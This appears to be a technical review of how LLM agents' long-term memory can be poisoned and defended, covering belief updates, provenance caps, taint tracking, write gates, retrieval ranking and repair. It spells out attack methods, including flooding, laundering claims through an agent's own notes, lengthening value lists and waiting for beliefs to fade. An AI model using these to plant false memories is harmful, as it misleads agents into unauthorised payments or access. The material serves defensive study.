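Forged notes like FARMA's succeed because an agent treats whatever it has stored as settled. A memory could instead record how likely each statement is to be true. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that most systems reduce uncertain evidence to a single conclusion, and the agent then stops looking for evidence that might contradict it. For example, an agent that remembers an online service failing is less likely to try it again, so it may never learn that the service now works.

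*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory that holds a probability for each possible value of an attribute. For a supplier's delivery time, the purchasing assistant might hold a probability of 0.9 for five days and 0.1 for two. Each new observation shifts these probabilities, and the observation's estimated reliability determines how far and in which direction.

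### How an observation changes a belief

Nous uses Bayes' rule. Let n be the number of values on the list and r the reliability, meaning the probability that the observation states the true value. For each value v:

L(v) = r if the observation states v, otherwise (1 − r) / (n − 1)

new p(v) = L(v) · p(v) / (the sum of L · p over all values)

The first line divides the remaining probability, 1 − r, evenly among the values other than the one stated in the observation. The second makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

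Suppose the assistant now reads that the supplier delivers in two days. The effect depends on r:

| Reliability of the observation | Probability of two days afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 10% (no change) |
| 0.2 | 3% |

In the last row, the assistant believes the claim less after receiving it. With only two possible values, a source that is right 20% of the time is wrong 80% of the time, so the formula treats its statement as evidence for the other value.

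Nous saves a record of each update, with the probabilities before and after, the surprise in bits, the time and the supporting text. An owner can use these records to trace how a belief developed. When no new evidence arrives, the belief fades towards equal probabilities for all values. For example, if there are two possible values and one has a probability of 0.9, that probability falls to 0.7 when the belief has faded halfway.

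### Why the update made no difference on LoCoMo

Singh first tested the update on three LoCoMo conversations, assigning every observation the same reliability. Replacing the update with a rule that keeps the newest value did not reduce accuracy. Singh attributes this to the scarcity of contradictory, low-reliability evidence in ordinary conversations.

The formula supports this explanation. If all observations have the same r, the odds between two values depend only on how many more times Nous has observed one than the other, apart from the effect of fading. The update then gives a different answer from the newest-value rule only when the latest statement contradicts a more frequent one. In an honest conversation, the latest statement is often right in such cases because something has changed.

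Singh did not repeat the LoCoMo test with differing reliabilities, so there is no evidence that varying them would improve results on it. The test also used three conversations, which may be too few to show a small effect. On the full benchmark, Nous and A-Mem each did better on two of the four question types, but they used different language models.

Scores on LoCoMo also depend heavily on how the answers are marked. Nous's answers averaged 32.45 when Singh measured their overlap with the reference answers, but 59.97 when a language model accepted any answer with the right key facts. The original version of the paper presented the higher scores as the stricter measure, and Singh corrected this in the July revision. On open-domain questions, the language model approved 62.5% of the answers, although the retrieved memories contained only 47.5% of the words in the reference answers. It was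 therefore accepting some answers that the memory did not support.

### A benchmark with contradictions

Singh wrote 60 scenarios of five kinds, with contradictory or outdated statements, to test the update where it should matter. Nous estimated the reliability of each observation from words and phrases that show how sure the speaker is. "The supplier delivers in five days" would get a high value, and "I think someone mentioned two days" a lower one. Confident wording received 0.95 on average.

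Nous got 100% of the scenarios right. A rule that keeps the newest value got 67%, and a language model that read the whole raw memory got 90%. Most of the advantage came from resisting noise, such as a doubtful remark that arrives after a reliable statement. The newest-value rule accepts the remark, while Nous gives it little weight.

The lead over the language model is about six scenarios out of 60, so a few different scenarios could change it. The comparison with the newest-value rule is clearer, but both results depend on a link between confidence and truth. When Singh reversed this link by giving the false statements the more confident wording, Nous's score fell to 0.

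That inversion is plausible. A careful engineer may write that a part "should" fit, while a salesperson who has never seen the machine promises that it will. The supplier who wants to sell food containers has a clear incentive to state as plain fact that it holds a food-safety certificate.

### Confident falsehoods and lost hedges

Singh then gave the estimator confidently worded falsehoods, and it assigned them a reliability of 0.96, slightly above its average for confident statements. With two possible values, four such falsehoods are enough to outweigh four observations of the true value at 0.95.

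Language models make the same mistake when they use memories directly. In Kwon (2026), *Manufactured Confidence*, an agent decided whether to grant requests from an employee called Alice, who had permission only to view files. Its memory contained different wordings of the false claim that she was an administrator. The table gives the share of requests the agent wrongly granted.

| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
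|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test, so it doesn't mean that the models were equally easy to mislead. The difference between the flat and hedged wordings is more informative. The word "probably" reduced wrong grants for every model, but most models treated "reportedly" much like a flat statement. Naming an ordinary user as the source made a substantial difference only for Haiku.

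An estimator that relies on hedges can use them only if they survive extraction. Kwon planted hedged remarks in two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, and both rewrote every one as a confident fact. A store that kept each turn word for word preserved all the hedges. If Nous estimated reliability from Mem0's output, a rumour and a verified record could look the same, so Nous would have to read the original wording before extraction.

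This loss can do harm without an attacker. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The agent then granted 69% of the requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none. Each figure comes from only 16 requests.

Keeping the original wording would help with honest rumours and guesses, but an attacker can leave out the hedges. Scoring other features of the content has a similar weakness. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, used a trust score for an agent that searches patient records. The score combined several signals, including checks of the agent's code and of whether an entry was relevant. They found that the threshold needed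 careful adjustment, because a strict one could block every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

### A cap that confident wording cannot raise

Singh's remedy is to limit reliability by provenance, the recorded origin of an observation:

r = min(provenance, content)

A claim's reliability, r, is the lower of two scores, provenance (the trust assigned to the source) and content (the reliability estimated from the wording). Wording can therefore lower r but cannot raise it above the source's provenance score. If the supplier's own page has a provenance of 0.2 and its wording scores 0.96, r is 0.2. If the certification body's register has a provenance of 0.95 but its wording, that a certificate "may have expired", scores 0.4, r is 0.4.

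An average would give the supplier's page a score of 0.58. If there were two possible values, 37 repetitions of a false value would then outweigh four trusted observations at 0.95. The weighted sums in A-MAC and in Zahn and Chana's gate have the same weakness.

The software has to apply this cap because Kwon's results suggest that naming the source in the memory's text isn't enough. The words "a user states" had little effect on most models, and a forged reference to an official record worked as well as a flat statement.

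Singh tested the rule against a flood, in which an attacker repeats one false value many times through a low-trust channel. With 50 false observations, the attack succeeded 0% of the time against Nous with the cap and 100% against the simpler alternatives. According to Singh, the defence holds when the attacker's cap is 0.5 or lower and fails when it is above about 0.55.

### How the number of values changes the result

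The flood test shows that 50 repetitions can fail to change a belief, but the formula shows that the outcome depends on how many values the attribute can have. The calculations below use Singh's formula but are not results Singh reports. They assume that all values start with equal probability.

An observation multiplies the odds of the value it states, compared with any other value, by this ratio:

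r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

With two values and r = 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. Each repetition of the false value cuts its odds relative to the true value to a quarter of what they were. Repetition therefore strengthens belief in the true value, and the attacker cannot make the false value win however often they repeat it.

The assistant also treats an honest correction from the same channel as evidence for the outdated belief. If it is 90% sure that delivery takes five days and the supplier correctly announces on its page that delivery now takes two, the assistant's confidence in the five-day figure rises to 97%, and a second honest notice raises it further.

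With ten possible values, the ratio is 2.25, so the same observation supports the value it states. A source that is right 20% of the time does better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. Repeating a false observation therefore helps the attacker. The table shows how many false observations at r = 0.2 it takes to outweigh four trusted observations at 0.95.

| Possible values | Effect of each false observation on the odds | Repetitions needed |
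|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 0.25 | No number is enough |
| 5 | × 1 | No number is enough |
| 7 | × 1.5 | 47 |
| 10 | × 2.25 | 26 |
| 20 | × 4.75 | 16 |

Trusted observations also become stronger as the list of values grows, but not fast enough to offset the repetitions. With ten values, four observations at 0.95 multiply the odds of the true value by 171⁴, or about 855 million, while twenty-six observations at 0.2 multiply the odds of the false one by 2.25²⁶, or about 1.4 billion.

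Singh doesn't state how many possible values the flood test used, or how reliable its trusted observations were. The description mentions one true value and one false one, and the reported limits also suggest two. With two values, four trusted observations with a reliability of 0.95, and 50 false ones, the formula gives a breaking point at a cap of about 0.56, close to Singh's figure of about 0.55. With ten values, the breaking point would be about 0.14, so a cap of 0.2 would be too high. The 0% result is therefore good evidence for attributes with two possible values, such as whether a supplier has a certificate, but not for attributes with many, such as delivery times, addresses or prices.

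The list can also grow, because Nous adds each new value it observes, with a very low starting probability. An attacker could first send several different false delivery times to lengthen the list, then repeat the one they want the assistant to believe.

The attack is even easier if the attacker waits for the assistant's belief to fade. Suppose there are ten values, the assistant has four trusted observations of the true one, and half of its belief then fades because nothing new arrives. The true value now has a probability of 55% and each of the others has 5%. At r = 0.2, three repetitions are enough to put a false value ahead, compared with 26 before the fading.

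Part of the problem is that the formula treats 26 notices from the same seller as independent evidence. The system could limit how much any source contributes in total, although an attacker with many websites or accounts could get around that, as with trust scores. It could also raise r to 1/n whenever r is lower than that, so that a distrusted claim would have no effect instead of counting against itself. With two values, this would set r at 0.5, and Singh reports that the defence still holds at that level. Honest corrections from a distrusted source would no longer backfire, but they wouldn't change the belief either.

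BeliefMem, the system in *Belief Memory*, instead gives each possible conclusion its own probability and updates it by noisy-OR, the type of formula that Zahn and Chana use to combine routes to a fact. In the basic version of noisy-OR, ten pieces of evidence, each with a weight of 0.2, raise a conclusion's probability to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and 50 raise it to almost 100%. Evidence for one conclusion doesn't lower the probability of the others, so a falsehood that floods the memory could end up as probable as a well-supported truth. How well BeliefMem resists a flood would depend on how it weights repeated evidence and chooses between conclusions.

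Legitimate records can still crowd out planted ones in memories that don't calculate probabilities, as they did in MemoryDojo. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used MINJA to attack the patient-record agent. With GPT-4o-mini, 62% of the attacks succeeded when the agent's memory was empty, but only 6.67% succeeded when it already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient concerned.

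### When the wrong origin is attached

The cap protects the agent only if the system correctly identifies where each claim came from. In Singh's experiments, the test program assigned each source the correct level of trust, and the data were synthetic. A working assistant would have to decide for itself how far to trust a marketplace, a forwarded email or a page it has never visited, and Singh did not measure how often it would be right.

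An attacker can also launder a claim by passing it through a trusted tool or agent so that it appears to come from there. For example, the assistant might read the supplier's page and write in its own notes that the supplier has a food-safety certificate. If the system trusts the assistant's notes at 0.95, the claim's cap rises from 0.2 to 0.95. When Singh allowed laundering, attack success returned to 100%.

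The usual answer is taint tracking, which marks anything derived from an untrusted origin as untrusted too. The note about the certificate would then keep the cap of 0.2. Singh describes what taint tracking would need to do for Nous but did not build it, so the 0% result applies only to claims that reach the memory directly.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* measured laundering with eight language models. In the laundered attacks, the attacker's claims passed through the agent's own summaries or a trusted tool, or appeared in several planted copies that seemed to agree. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out a consequential action, such as a payment. A defence that scored trust from content stopped every direct attack, but 68% of the laundered ones succeeded, the same share as with no defence.

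In a separate test with three models, a language model rated each memory from 0 to 100 for how malicious it seemed, and the system blocked memories that scored above a threshold. Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem.

| Threshold for blocking | Legitimate actions blocked | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
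| 75 | 0% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 55.6% |

The judge could stop all the attacks only by blocking all the legitimate actions too. Once an agent has rewritten a planted claim in its own words, the claim can read just like a genuine note. The percentages for legitimate actions come from only 27 cases, so they are uncertain.

### What the cap costs

Some true corrections come only from low-trust sources. Singh found that the cap reduced accuracy on these corrections from 100% to 54%. For an attribute with two values, a cap of 0.2 would block every such correction, so the ones that succeeded probably came through channels with higher caps or concerned attributes with more values.

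If the supplier really has moved from five days to two and announces it only on its own page, the assistant keeps giving the old figure. It may also become more confident in that figure each time it reads the announcement. Raising the supplier's cap would let the correction through, but it would also let through a lie posted on the same page, because r depends on the source and the wording, which can be identical for both.

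Telling an agent to distrust its memory has a similar drawback. Kwon's access agent stopped wrongly granting requests when it was told not to rely on a remembered clearance and to refer doubtful cases to a person. But it also referred every request for which the remembered clearance was correct. A milder measure, labeling the memory as unverified, caused unnecessary referrals in 0% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

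The agent did much better when it could look Alice up in a staff directory. With the directory, three models denied the requests that exceeded her real permissions, granted the legitimate ones and referred none. Kwon's directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is outdated or an attacker has altered it too.

In a memory like Nous, a distrusted correction could prompt such a check, much as a surprising claim could, though Singh didn't test this. When the supplier's page announces two-day delivery, the assistant could compare the dates on the firm's recent orders and deliveries. If they confirm the change, the assistant would update its belief from this trusted evidence and could leave the supplier's cap at 0.2.

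## Tracking origin and controlling who may write

Singh's cap kept a claim from seeming more reliable than its source, but it failed once the agent had rewritten the claim and lost track of the source. Some systems therefore try to keep the origin attached through every rewrite, and others stop the agent from writing to memory directly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, observes that most research treats writing as a question of what to extract and how to rank it. It argues that a record should get its provenance and authority when it is written, because no later stage can control a record that lacks them.

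### Taint tracking on one claim

Suppose the purchasing assistant's software uses taint tracking, marking trusted text with a 0 and text from outside with a 3, so a higher number means less trust.

1. The assistant opens the supplier's page, which claims a food-safety certificate. The software gives the page a 3 because it came from the web.
2. A summary tool that the firm trusts shortens the page to "Certified supplier, delivers in five days". The tool works correctly, but its input had a 3, so the summary gets a 3 too.
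3. The assistant merges the summary with an employee's note, which has a 0 and says that the firm needs food containers by June. The merged note takes the higher of the two marks, which is 3.
4. The memory system stores the merged note with its mark and with links to the texts it came from, called its parents.
5. Three months later, the assistant wants to place an order based on this note. The software reads the mark and refuses the order, or asks the employee to confirm it.

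Without the copied mark, step 2 would have laundered the supplier's claim.

Ordinary software computes each value from known inputs, so copying the marks is simple. A language model reads everything in its context window and writes new text, with no record of which passage led to which sentence. At step 3, the assistant might write "Use the certified supplier for the June order" and list only the employee's note as a parent. The word "certified" would then repeat the claim without its mark. The mark is also lost if the employee copies the claim into her own note, because the software gives her notes a 0.

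*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measured a similar loss with once-valid facts that a newer record had replaced. A filter that removed the revoked records cut unsafe decisions from 358 out of 810 to none, but that test discarded each decision after scoring it. When agents saved the decisions they had based on revoked facts, as an agent with write access normally would, unsafe decisions returned. The filter did not remove the saved decisions because they were new records, not revoked ones.

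To avoid losing marks, the software could mark everything the model writes while any outside text is in the context window. The marks then spread quickly. If 20% of notes are marked and each new note draws on five notes chosen at random, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the new notes stay unmarked. If the next round of notes draws on five of those, fewer than 1% do. Once nearly every note is marked, the mark no longer separates the supplier's claims from the employee's instructions. The assistant can then do very little if it refuses to act on marked notes, but accepting them leaves it with no protection.

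### How MemLineage records and enforces derivation

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory layer designed to keep the marks without blocking everything. Each entry lists its writer, its parents and a trust level from 0 to 3, and carries the writer's digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce this signature, and it stops matching if anyone changes the entry, so an attacker can't lower a stored mark without being detected. A log records every entry, and deleting an entry adds a line to the log instead of removing one.

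A signature proves who wrote an entry but not where the writer got the information. MemLineage therefore gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced the new entry:

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among the parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, w is the weight and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.3, the supplier's page has a weight of 0.5 and the employee's note has a weight of 0.9. The page's weight is above τ, so the merged note gets a 3 from the page. If the page's weight were 0.2, the software would ignore the page and the merged note would get a 0.

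The simplest way to set the weights is to give everything in the context a 1, which marks everything. A second language model can estimate the weights more selectively, but this requires an extra call for each write. Ouyang and Hou also describe reading the influence from the model's internal attention values, but leave testing this method for later.

The agent can still use marked entries to answer ordinary questions. The software checks them only before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email. It can then refuse the action, ask the user, or remove the outside text and let the agent try again. It can also check each detail of the action separately, so an agent may pay a bill while a marked note is in its context, as long as the account number comes from a trusted source. If the number came from the attacker's note and a trusted bill contains the right one, the software uses the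 number from the bill instead.

In 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and outside text, a gate that marked the whole context allowed none. The finer check of each detail blocked the attacker's value in all 13 and still let 9 of the actions finish.

### MemLineage's results and costs

Ouyang and Hou's main test used scripted attacks and no language model. One attack stored an entry from an unregistered writer, another stored a poisoned entry under the agent's own name, and a third passed a claim through the agent's summary. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the entry from the unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three. Each result is a single deterministic check, so it confirms that the rules work as designed but does not measure how often an attack would succeed in practice.

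They also ran a two-session test with real models. The agent summarised an outside document in the first session, and the summary could lead it to send an email in the second. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 25% of 20 runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 20% of 10 runs. With MemLineage, neither did, although with so few runs the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28% respectively. GPT-5.2 never tried to send the email, so its runs provide no evidence about the defence.

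In six banking tests with an agent set up to trust the output of its tools, every attack succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six ordinary tasks when the attacker's payments were refused, no more than without a defence, and four when the attacker's values were replaced with correct ones. But the correct values came from the benchmark's answers, and a firm would have to get them from bills and contact lists with reliable labels.

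Apart from the extra model call for estimating weights, the added computing time is small. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7, compared with 100 to 1,000 for a typical model call.

The more serious weakness is that an entry counts as trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. Ouyang and Hou show three ways to exploit this.

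- The agent omits the outside parent when it writes the entry.
- The attacker's text appears among trusted material, which pushes its weight below the threshold. With τ at 0.3, an attack with a weight of 0.2 succeeded and one with 0.5 failed.
- The claim passes through a long chain of summaries. In one schedule the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, so the fifth summary has a weight of 0.22 and loses the mark.

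Stricter settings stopped these attacks in the same scripted tests. One setting blocks any sensitive action based on an entry without parents. A reminder that the user typed has no parents either, so the agent would not act on it until the user confirmed it.

### An agent without write permission

MemLineage assumes that an attacker can't insert entries with false records attached, but in MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code, a script overwrote the memory files. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* presents Mediated Write-Path, a design in which the program that runs the agent has no permission to write to memory. The program submits each candidate entry to a single gate, and only the gate can commit an update. This could stop a script like MemoryTrap's if the script can't get the gate's credentials.

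Mediated Write-Path separates two failures that other studies often combine. A rejected claim can contaminate the store, or it can leak into the model's next turn. If the gate rejects the false certificate but the claim stays in the context window, the assistant may still recommend the supplier. The paper therefore uses the gate's verdict to control both what enters memory and what the agent receives next.

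The paper requires that a rejected candidate leave no database record or embedding in the store and not advance the memory's version number. A comparison system used the same rules but wrote each candidate first and removed it if the gate rejected it. Removing the candidate did not undo the change to the version number, and the candidate had been readable until then.

In controlled tests with correct source labels, Mediated Write-Path met this standard in all 150 attack trials. Connecting the gate to the agent's next turn cut leakage from 100% to 0%. But the gate accepted every tested false entry that came from a permitted source and contained no suspicious keywords. It also depends on the labels. With 20% of them wrong at random, the gate still blocked at least 86.7% of the attacks that depended on a label. Its protection collapsed when the attacker forged the relevant labels, and outcome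 feedback had the same weakness.

A controlled write path need not be slow. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports a median of 17.2 milliseconds per write with a policy check and a permanent log. The check took microseconds, and nearly all the overhead came from saving the log safely.

### Plain lies against screening and ranking

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how useful a defended memory remains when it contains false information. The memory was Aegis, a product of Karunanidhi's own company, and the test used 120 questions from LongMemEval. For each question, a language model received the true answer, invented a false one and wrote three short conversations that stated it. The 360 planted conversations made up about 1.2% of the memory, contained no instructions and looked ordinary.

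Aegis screens text before storing it, but it rejected none of the 360. It did better against hidden instructions, catching 83.2% of them in a standard test when a language model was the last step, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. The paper's abstract reports the 83.2% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate is for a version without the language model, which caught 62.0%. Karunanidhi concludes that no filter can recognise a plain lie from its text alone, because the filter would already need to have the right answer. The gates based on importance or novelty failed for the same reason.

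Aegis's other defence ranks memories partly by origin when it retrieves them:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

The full formula has other terms, such as age, but similarity and trust decide the result here. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside text. The original weights were 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, so a memory from the user's conversations gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points from trust. An outside memory needed 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 more similarity to make up the difference. The planted notes exceeded this, with an advantage of 0.32, because they reused the wording of the question. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544.

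| Contents of memory | Ranking by origin | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | Not part of the test | 85.0% |
| Planted notes | Off | 30.0% |
| Planted notes | Original weights | 31.7% |
| Planted notes | Stronger weights | 47.5% |
| Planted notes and many harmless outside notes | Off | 31.7% |
| Planted notes and many harmless outside notes | Stronger weights | 70.0% |
| True answers from outside, nothing planted | Off | 85.8% |
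| True answers from outside, nothing planted | Stronger weights | 4.2% |

The original weights had no measurable effect. Aegis retrieved 15 memories per question and planted notes made up 20% of them, so all three planted notes were usually retrieved. The stronger weights helped, most of all when memory also contained many harmless outside notes. But none of the harmless notes held an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats the 70.0% as an upper limit on the benefit.

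The last two rows show that when the true answers had come from outside, the stronger weights kept all of them out of the retrieved memories, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. The agent mostly declined to answer instead of giving wrong answers. Yet in the earlier test with the same weights, planted notes still made up 8.8% of what Aegis retrieved. Their writer had tailored them to the questions, while the honest outside text had not been tailored.

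Karunanidhi argues that no weight would work, because any weight strong enough to stop a skilled attacker also shuts out honest outside text. The experiment tried only two settings, so the argument rests on the formula and on the similarities in one dataset. The suggested alternative is a quota that limits how much of the retrieved text may come from outside without excluding it entirely, but nobody has built or tested it yet.

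The attacker wrote each lie once and didn't adjust it after seeing what the system retrieved. Karunanidhi therefore calls the measured damage a lower bound and the measured benefit of the defences an upper bound. Those bounds are right for an attacker who can experiment, but the attacker in this test also knew the exact questions. An outsider who had to guess them might do less damage than this attacker did.

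### When the origin is right and the claim is wrong

Even a perfect record of origin shows only who made a claim, not whether it is true. The certification body's register may still list a certificate the body withdrew last week, or an attacker may have taken over an account that can edit the register. MemLineage would accept either entry because the signature and trust level are correct. Zahn and Chana's gate lost accuracy quickly when verified sources contained false facts, even though its source records were accurate.

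Untrusted sources can also be right. For example, a supplier's own page may be the only source that announces a faster delivery time. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the answers a firm needs come only from outside sources, the stronger weights would leave about 10% of otherwise answerable questions unanswered. The actual share is unknown and probably varies a great deal. An assistant that looks for new suppliers depends on outside text much more than one that keeps its owner's diary.

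### Quarantine, confirmation and expiry

A system that can't determine whether a claim is true can store it separately until there is more evidence, as SAGE-Mem does and as Zahn and Chana's archive does. *MemTX* (2026) takes new memories through several stages and delays irreversible actions until the memories they rely on have matured. An employee could then read the supplier's claim on the first day but couldn't yet place an order based on it.

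Quarantine takes up the user's time, and SAGE-Mem's strict setting also made the agent fail many of its ordinary tasks. The MemTX paper reports overhead close to that of the systems it was compared with. Content can still get around MemTX's protections when the agent transcribes it or retries a step, which the paper describes as an open problem.

Asking users can release a true claim sooner, and it may be the only way to check preferences and private contacts, but it interrupts them. The approval rule that researchers tried on OpenClaw blocked most legitimate updates along with the planted ones, and the test did not show whether owners would recognise a false claim when asked. An employee who has never heard of the supplier can't judge the certificate without looking it up.

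MemLineage's option to ask users interrupts them less often, because it asks only when a marked entry is about to be used to justify a sensitive action. Ouyang and Hou's main tests refused such actions automatically, so they don't show how users would respond. The question also has to show the claim and its origin, or users may not see what they are approving, as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini. Users could instead edit the memory themselves, but *Always-On Agents* points out that such an interface may not catch an edit that contradicts the rest of memory.

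Expiry removes claims without anyone having to judge them. If outside claims expired after 30 days, the false certificate would be gone when the employee asked about food containers three months later. But a colleague's correct new address would also be gone if it had arrived in an outside email, and the agent would have to find it again. A 30-day limit would not stop an attacker who expects a purchase next week. A false claim can also outlast the limit if the agent saves a new note based on it, just as saved decisions escaped the filter for revoked records. The studies of planted memories described so far did not test a fixed expiry date, so the evidence for this response is weaker than for the other two.

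### Repairing memory afterwards

A system can also store the claim and weaken it later if it looks suspicious. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe DREAM, which tests the stored memories between tasks. It adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and measures how well the memory withstands the change. If a memory scores well below the average, DREAM raises its suspicion score, s. Each memory also has a weight, w, which multiplies its similarity to a question during retrieval. For a suspicious memory the weight shrinks in each round:

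next w = w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − c)

λ₀ and k are constants, and c is the memory's record of helping with successful tasks. With Liu and colleagues' settings for patient records (λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10), a memory with a suspicion of 0.5 and no record of success keeps 9% of its weight after one round. With a success record of 0.9, it keeps 79%. An attacker who can forge successful outcomes could therefore protect a planted memory.

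Liu and colleagues tested DREAM with two language models, on an agent that searches patient records and one that answers general questions. They attacked the agents with AgentPoison, which plants memories tuned to come up when a question contains a trigger phrase. Without a defence, between 37.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded from start to finish. With DREAM, at most 3.7% did, compared with up to 65.2% with A-MemGuard. The agents also answered more ordinary questions correctly with DREAM than without a defence. DREAM did equally well against MINJA on patient records. On general questions, it let through 12.0% of MINJA attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5, while another defence stopped them all in each case.

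For ten questions, DREAM took 178 seconds, less than half as long as A-MemGuard, and used 37.7% fewer tokens. However, it may weaken harmless memories that the user seldom needs. The published rule strengthens a memory only if its success record is above 0.5, and weakens all others. Applied literally, this rule would leave a harmless memory with no record at only 2% of its weight after ten rounds. Liu and colleagues' plots show harmless memories staying near full weight, so the software may weaken them less than the formula does.

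The explanation of why DREAM works is less convincing than its results. Two of the three parts of its score are sim, the similarity between the original and the noisy embedding, and a "coherence" value equal to e^(2(sim − 1)). Coherence always rises and falls with similarity, so it can't rank memories differently. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that similarity barely separates planted memories from harmless ones, while coherence separates them clearly. Their results from removing parts of the score are also erratic. On patient records, 77% of attacks succeeded with coherence removed, but only about 2% succeeded with both coherence and similarity removed.

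They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the noise test could try to write memories that pass it, though they consider this difficult. Ordinary lies may be harder for the test to catch. AgentPoison's memories have unusual embeddings because the attacker optimised them, and even MINJA relies on specially written queries. A true and a false statement about a certificate would have nearly the same embedding, and DREAM has not been tested on lies as plain as Karunanidhi's.

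Repair also has to reach whatever the agent derived from the bad memory. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), which studies the deletion of personal information, found that the worst remnants disappeared only when the system deleted the original text and also treated the memories derived from it. MemTX includes a repair that follows the links between a memory and those derived from it, and MemLineage's lists of parents could support a similar repair. Both would miss a derived memory whose link the agent never recorded.

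If the false claim replaced a true one, the system also needs the old value. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory that keeps replaced values, much like Zahn and Chana's version chains. Withdrawing the newer value restored the earlier one in every test.
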